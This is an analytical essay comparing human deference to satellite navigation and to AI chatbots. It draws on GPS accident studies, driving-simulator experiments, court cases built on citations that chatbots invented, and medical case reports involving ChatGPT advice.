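Yun and Bickmore describe people as more cautious with chatbots because they rarely checked or followed the advice. Only the low rate of following can be a sign of caution. People also rarely cross-checked information from health forums (23% of the time) and health apps (11%). They cross-checked information from search engines most often, perhaps because a list of links makes people more likely to compare sources.

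The published percentages don't show how many people followed advice without checking it, because some of those who followed a chatbot's advice may also have checked it. The share who followed advice without checking it could be anywhere from 29% to 48% for chatbots and from 14% to 50% for search engines. These ranges overlap, so either group could have deferred more.

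## Satellite navigation accidents and chatbot mishaps

Saved conversations and browsing histories seldom show whether a tool's mistake hurt anyone. Accident reports and court records trace harm back to the tool. They show people following wrong directions and relying on invented facts when money, health or their lives were at stake, but they mostly leave out people who noticed a mistake in time.

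### Wrecked cars and stranded drivers

For *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) collected news reports of serious incidents involving satellite navigation, because none of the police departments and agencies they contacted kept a suitable record. They searched a news database for English-language stories published since 2010 and found 408 relevant articles. After removing opinion columns and duplicate accounts, they had 158 incidents. Two team members with degrees in geography and computing agreed on categories and separately classified the same 40 stories. Their answers matched well, so they divided the rest between them.

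| Kind of incident | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crash involving only one vehicle | 51 | 32% |
| Crash with another vehicle | 26 | 17% |
| Crash with a pedestrian or cyclist | 13 | 8% |
| Stranded or stuck | 31 | 20% |
| Long detour | 25 | 16% |
| Driving on the wrong side of the road | 7 | 4% |
| Trespassing | 5 | 3% |

About 45 of the incidents were fatal, killing 52 people, two of them children. Another 23 caused serious injuries. In a milder case, a group of skiers heading for the resort of La Plagne in the Alps arrived in Plagne, a town 715 km away.

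Not all of these deaths resulted from deference, since a driver distracted by the screen can kill someone even when the route is correct. In 21 of the fatal incidents the driver was distracted, and in five of those the driver was using a feature that wasn't needed for navigation. One driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map.

The coders identified a technological cause for about 120 of the 158 incidents. In 64 of them, the map had missing or incorrect information about the road. The most common errors and omissions involved the road's physical character, such as its width or surface, and contributed to 30 incidents. Lin and colleagues report this as "over 24%" of the incidents with a known cause, but it is 19% of all incidents. In another 17, the clearance height of a bridge or other obstacle was missing from the map or incorrect.

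Missing data explains why a device gave a bad instruction, and unfamiliarity with the area probably explains part of why the driver followed it. In the stories that made clear whether the driver was local, 78% of drivers were not. One woman who drove into a swamp said, "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay." However, people also use navigation more when they are away from home, so the 78% doesn't prove that drivers are more deferential in unfamiliar areas.

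One of the incidents shows how a reasonable mistake can turn into blind obedience. A man was driving at night towards a motorway entrance beside a railway track. His device told him to turn right, which could have meant either the entrance or the track, and he turned onto the track. He was still driving along it ten kilometres later when a train came towards him. He jumped out and survived, but the train destroyed his car.

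The first turn is easy to excuse, since it was dark and the instruction was ambiguous, but he then drove ten kilometres, and even at 60 km/h that gave him ten minutes to notice the rails, which is harder to excuse. The screen may have reassured him by showing the car on the right road. Navigation devices correct for imprecise satellite signals by moving the car's position to the nearest road on the map, and Lin and colleagues think this probably misled drivers in three other incidents on railway tracks.

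Drivers also disregard signs that contradict the device. *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, an article from the Swiss National Science Foundation, describes a steep gravel hiking trail at Herisau that is closed to vehicles. Residents told a Swiss broadcaster that cars and delivery trucks looking for a nearby street kept getting stuck there. The foundation funded research by Eve Schade, Gian-Luca Savino and others, who found news reports of 90 incidents between 2010 and 2023 in which navigation systems disrupted traffic. Half of the disruptions were traffic jams, and a third involved heavy vehicles passing through, often on roads too small for them. Many of these drivers may have got the quicker route they wanted while residents put up with the disruption, so following the device could have been selfish without being gullible.

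### Hazards that drivers couldn't see

In 2015, Regina Murmura and her husband set out from Rio de Janeiro for Quintino Bocaiúva avenue, on the beachfront in neighbouring Niterói. According to IBTimes UK's *Brazil pensioner Regina Murmura killed after following SatNav into favela gunfire*, they used the navigation app Waze but ended up in Quintino Bocaiúva street, inside a favela, one of the poor, crowded districts that gangs often control. Gunmen fired more than 20 shots at the car and killed her.

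The couple might have caught the error before they left by comparing "street" with "avenue". Once they were on the road, they had much less warning than drivers heading onto rails or into a swamp would have. Drivers in this position defer to the app without ignoring evidence in front of them.

Such deaths have continued. In December 2024, an Argentine tourist driving his family back from Rio's statue of Christ followed his navigation system into a favela, where someone shot him twice. He later died in hospital. Daily Sabah's *Wrong turns lead into Rio de Janeiro’s deadly gang-run favelas* (2025), an article by the news agency AFP, reports that 19 people were shot in 2024 after entering favelas by accident, five of them fatally. This was the highest number since a local monitoring group began counting in 2016. The figure includes police officers, and some of the others may have got lost without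 an app. A resident of one favela said locals know to drive in slowly with the windows open and the hazard lights flashing, which visitors could not learn from the road signs.

### Wrong directions in a simulator

*Impact of Device Reliability and Route Exposure on Navigational Performance*, by Kennedy, Bliss and Nunes, describes a driving-simulator experiment that two of them published in 2013. A navigation aid gave drivers five correct directions and then told them to make an illegal left turn. Despite clear signs, 79.5% of the drivers turned. Of those, 72.7%, or about 58% of all the drivers, said they turned because of the device.

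Many of these drivers may never have seen the sign. In a closely related simulator study, *Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Driving Task* (Kennedy, 2012), 59 of 76 people failed to notice a no-left-turn sign. A driver who misses a sign isn't showing automation bias, which would mean choosing the device over the sign. But the device could still be the cause if having directions made drivers stop looking for signs. To find out, a researcher would need to know how many people miss the same sign while finding their own way.

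In the later experiment by Kennedy and colleagues, telling drivers that a navigation aid was less reliable made no detectable difference to their performance. Forty-one students drove a simulated ambulance twice, once with an aid they believed was 75% reliable and once with one they believed was 95% reliable. They drove about as fast and as far each time, and completed about as much of the task. The test was weak, because the students had already studied the route for 12 minutes and the researchers measured how well they drove instead of how often they followed the aid's directions. Still, the result resembles Hoem and Ervik's finding that a reminder of ChatGPT's errors had no measurable effect on trust.

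People also follow wrong directions on routes they have learned. In *Feedback and Direction Sources Influence Navigation Decision Making on Experienced Routes*, Li, Li and colleagues (2019) had 53 students travel each of six simulated routes three times. The students then travelled each route again with a simulated navigation device that was wrong at half of the junctions. Those who got no feedback on their turns chose correctly 87% of the time when the device was right and 52% when it was wrong.

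Among students who saw the correct turn after each choice, the gap disappeared. The published averages imply that they were right about 70% of the time whether the device was right or wrong. The average for the other group was also about 70%:

(0.87 + 0.52) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.70

Feedback therefore stopped the device from either misleading or helping people. They seem to have learned to ignore it, which was sensible when half of its directions were wrong. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, by contrast, feedback and payment made people more discerning. People can catch a wrong answer to a puzzle by doing the arithmetic, but students unsure of a turn could check the device only against their memory.

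Everyday drivers follow satellite navigation less obediently than accident reports suggest. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended Optimal Routes* (2019) reviews earlier research in which drivers often didn't take the fastest route, though in several of those studies nobody knew whether the drivers had been using navigation. Brown and Laurier's video recordings of ordinary journeys are better evidence, and they show drivers sometimes disregarding the device. Brown and Laurier treat driving with navigation as a skill, because drivers have to cope with inaccurate maps and badly timed instructions.

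Nevertheless, 91% of the 89 older drivers surveyed for *Use of GPS for Older Adults to Decrease Driving Risk* (2020) agreed that GPS directions were trustworthy, and more than half agreed strongly.

### Invented cases in court

In the best-known chatbot mishap, a legal brief cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The *Mata v Avianca sanctions order* (2023) recounts that Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee during a flight. The case moved to a federal court where his lawyer wasn't admitted to practise. A colleague therefore became the lawyer of record, while the original lawyer kept writing the briefs, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*.

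Avianca's lawyers questioned whether the decisions existed, and Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them. Ambrogi (2023) reports in *Court imposes sanctions on lawyers who filed bogus cases after relying on ChatGPT for legal research* that Castel wrote that the lawyers "doubled down" and only began to admit the truth on 25 May 2023. He found that they had acted in bad faith and consciously avoided learning the facts. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* adds that the two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 and write to each judge whom the brief had falsely named as the author of a decision.

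The lawyers showed deference when they filed the brief without looking up the cases, but deference doesn't explain their later conduct, because by then they had strong reason to doubt the citations and a lot to lose by admitting the error. Castel wrote that he might not have punished them if they had told the truth soon after Avianca's lawyers raised the problem.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps the most widely cited count of later cases. His *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and some in which AI use was only alleged. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

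The quarterly count seems to have peaked. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. The latest figures will probably rise, because Charlotin finds some decisions late. The database had 2,184 entries on 10 October and 150 more by 23 November. At most 117 of those 150 can date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 were older decisions.

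Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. If he is right, people are filing fewer invented cases mainly because chatbots invent fewer, not because people have become more careful. He also told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

Most of the people in the database aren't lawyers. In October, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

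Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected British incidents to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers. He warns that these shares don't show which group makes mistakes more often, because that would require knowing how many filings each group prepared with AI.

### Medical advice

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. His blood bromide level was about 230 times the upper limit of the normal range. He became paranoid, hallucinated,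 and spent three weeks in hospital.

Nobody knows exactly what ChatGPT told him, because his doctors never saw the conversation. He recalled reading that bromide could replace chloride, but the doctors think the answer probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning. The man had studied nutrition at college and regarded the diet as a personal experiment, so he may have used ChatGPT mainly to fill a gap in his own plan.

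Saenger, Hunger and colleagues (2024), in *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT*, describe another case, in which a man in his sixties had episodes of double vision after a heart procedure. The doctor who had performed it called the symptoms harmless but told him to see a general practitioner or go to an emergency department if they returned. When they did, he already suspected a stroke but hoped for a milder explanation that would save him the trip. He asked GPT-3.5 whether visual disturbance was possible after the procedure, and its answer reassured him.

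ChatGPT replied that such disturbances were possible and usually temporary, and he stayed at home. About 24 hours later, after a third episode, he called an ambulance. Doctors diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain that can precede a stroke. He recovered fully.

The word "caused" in the title of the case report is too strong. ChatGPT had also told the man to inform his doctor of any visual disturbance, but he didn't. When Saenger and colleagues asked whether the symptoms could mean a stroke, ChatGPT told them not to delay seeking medical care, whereas the man had worded his question in a way that invited the answer he wanted. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that OpenAI was training its products to prompt people to seek professional advice, but such a prompt didn't get this man to hospital.

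The way ChatGPT explained things may still have mattered. The man had rejected much the same reassurance from his doctor, who also called the symptoms harmless. He found the doctors' explanation partly incomprehensible but ChatGPT's answer "valuable, precise and understandable".

### Drivers and chatbot users compared

| | Satellite navigation | Invented court cases | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|
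| Time to decide | Often seconds | Usually days or weeks | Hours for the man with double vision, months for the man who took bromide |
| Warning signs | Road signs, water, rails or rough ground, but none for some hazards | Nothing in the text, but the case is missing from legal databases | Symptoms, which the patient may misread |
| Cost of checking | A look at the road, or a stop to study the map | A few minutes for each case | A call or visit to a doctor |
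| User's expertise | Able drivers, mostly away from home | Some lawyers, but more people without one | Patients |
| Delay before harm | Seconds to days | Weeks or months | Hours to months |

Chatbot users can blame time pressure less than drivers can. A driver approaching a junction must decide at once whether to turn, while Mata's lawyers had the training to look up six cases and could have spent an afternoon doing it. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that anyone can use to look up cases, though a person without a lawyer may not know that they exist.

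Drivers have less excuse in one respect, because a swamp is a more obvious warning than anything in an invented citation. Looking up a case takes a few minutes, but people who don't doubt it see no reason to check.

A driver whose satellite navigation directs them into a river knows at once that the device was wrong, but the man who took bromide did so for three months without recognising any sign that he should stop. Long delays can also hide cases, because a patient and their doctor may not connect an illness with bad advice the patient followed a year earlier.

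### Why case counts can't rank the tools

Charlotin has nearly 15 times as many cases as Lin and colleagues, but this doesn't mean that people defer more to chatbots. A court opponent has a strong motive to look for false citations, and a judge may then put them on record, whereas nobody checks car journeys in this way. The collections also have different thresholds, since a single false citation can qualify for Charlotin's database but a wrong turn that adds ten minutes to a drive doesn't make the news.

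Counts of injuries have a similar problem, because the number of known cases depends on three quantities:

Known cases = uses × share of uses that end in harm × share of harmful cases that someone reports

For both tools, the number of uses is very large and the two shares are unknown. SNSF says that more than a billion people use satellite navigation. If each made one journey a week, that would be about 52 billion journeys a year. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure of over 230 million people a week who ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. If each asked one question a week, that would be about 12 billion questions a year. The 158 navigation incidents come to roughly 23 a year. Suppose doctors publish two case reports a year about people harmed by a chatbot's advice.

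| | Harmful cases a year | Share that someone must have reported |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, harm in one use in a million | 52,000 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Navigation, harm in one use in 100 million | 520 | 1 in 23 |
| Chatbot, harm in one use in a million | 12,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Chatbot, harm in one use in 100 million | 120 | 1 in 60 |

All four reporting rates are plausible, so based on the known cases, asking a chatbot a health question could be 100 times as dangerous per use as satellite navigation, or one-hundredth as dangerous. Even an exact rate of harm would not measure deference, because harm also depends on how often each tool is wrong and how much damage its errors do.

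Reporters don't pick cases at random. Lin and colleagues warn that newspapers may favour fatal incidents, but also that some drivers die without leaving any evidence that a device misled them. Novelty probably affects coverage too. A lawyer who cited cases invented by a chatbot made international news in 2023, while a truck stuck under a bridge after following satellite navigation now receives little coverage even locally.

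Cases are much more useful for refuting claims about what deference requires. The man on the railway track followed a device that gave routes and couldn't hold a conversation, so a tool can lead people into danger without being conversational or covering a wide range of topics. Those features may still make deference more common or harder to break. Court records also suggest that a wide range isn't necessary. Vaquill found 117 American entries involving lawyers that named the AI tool, and in roughly 30 to 40 of them the tool was sold specifically for legal work.
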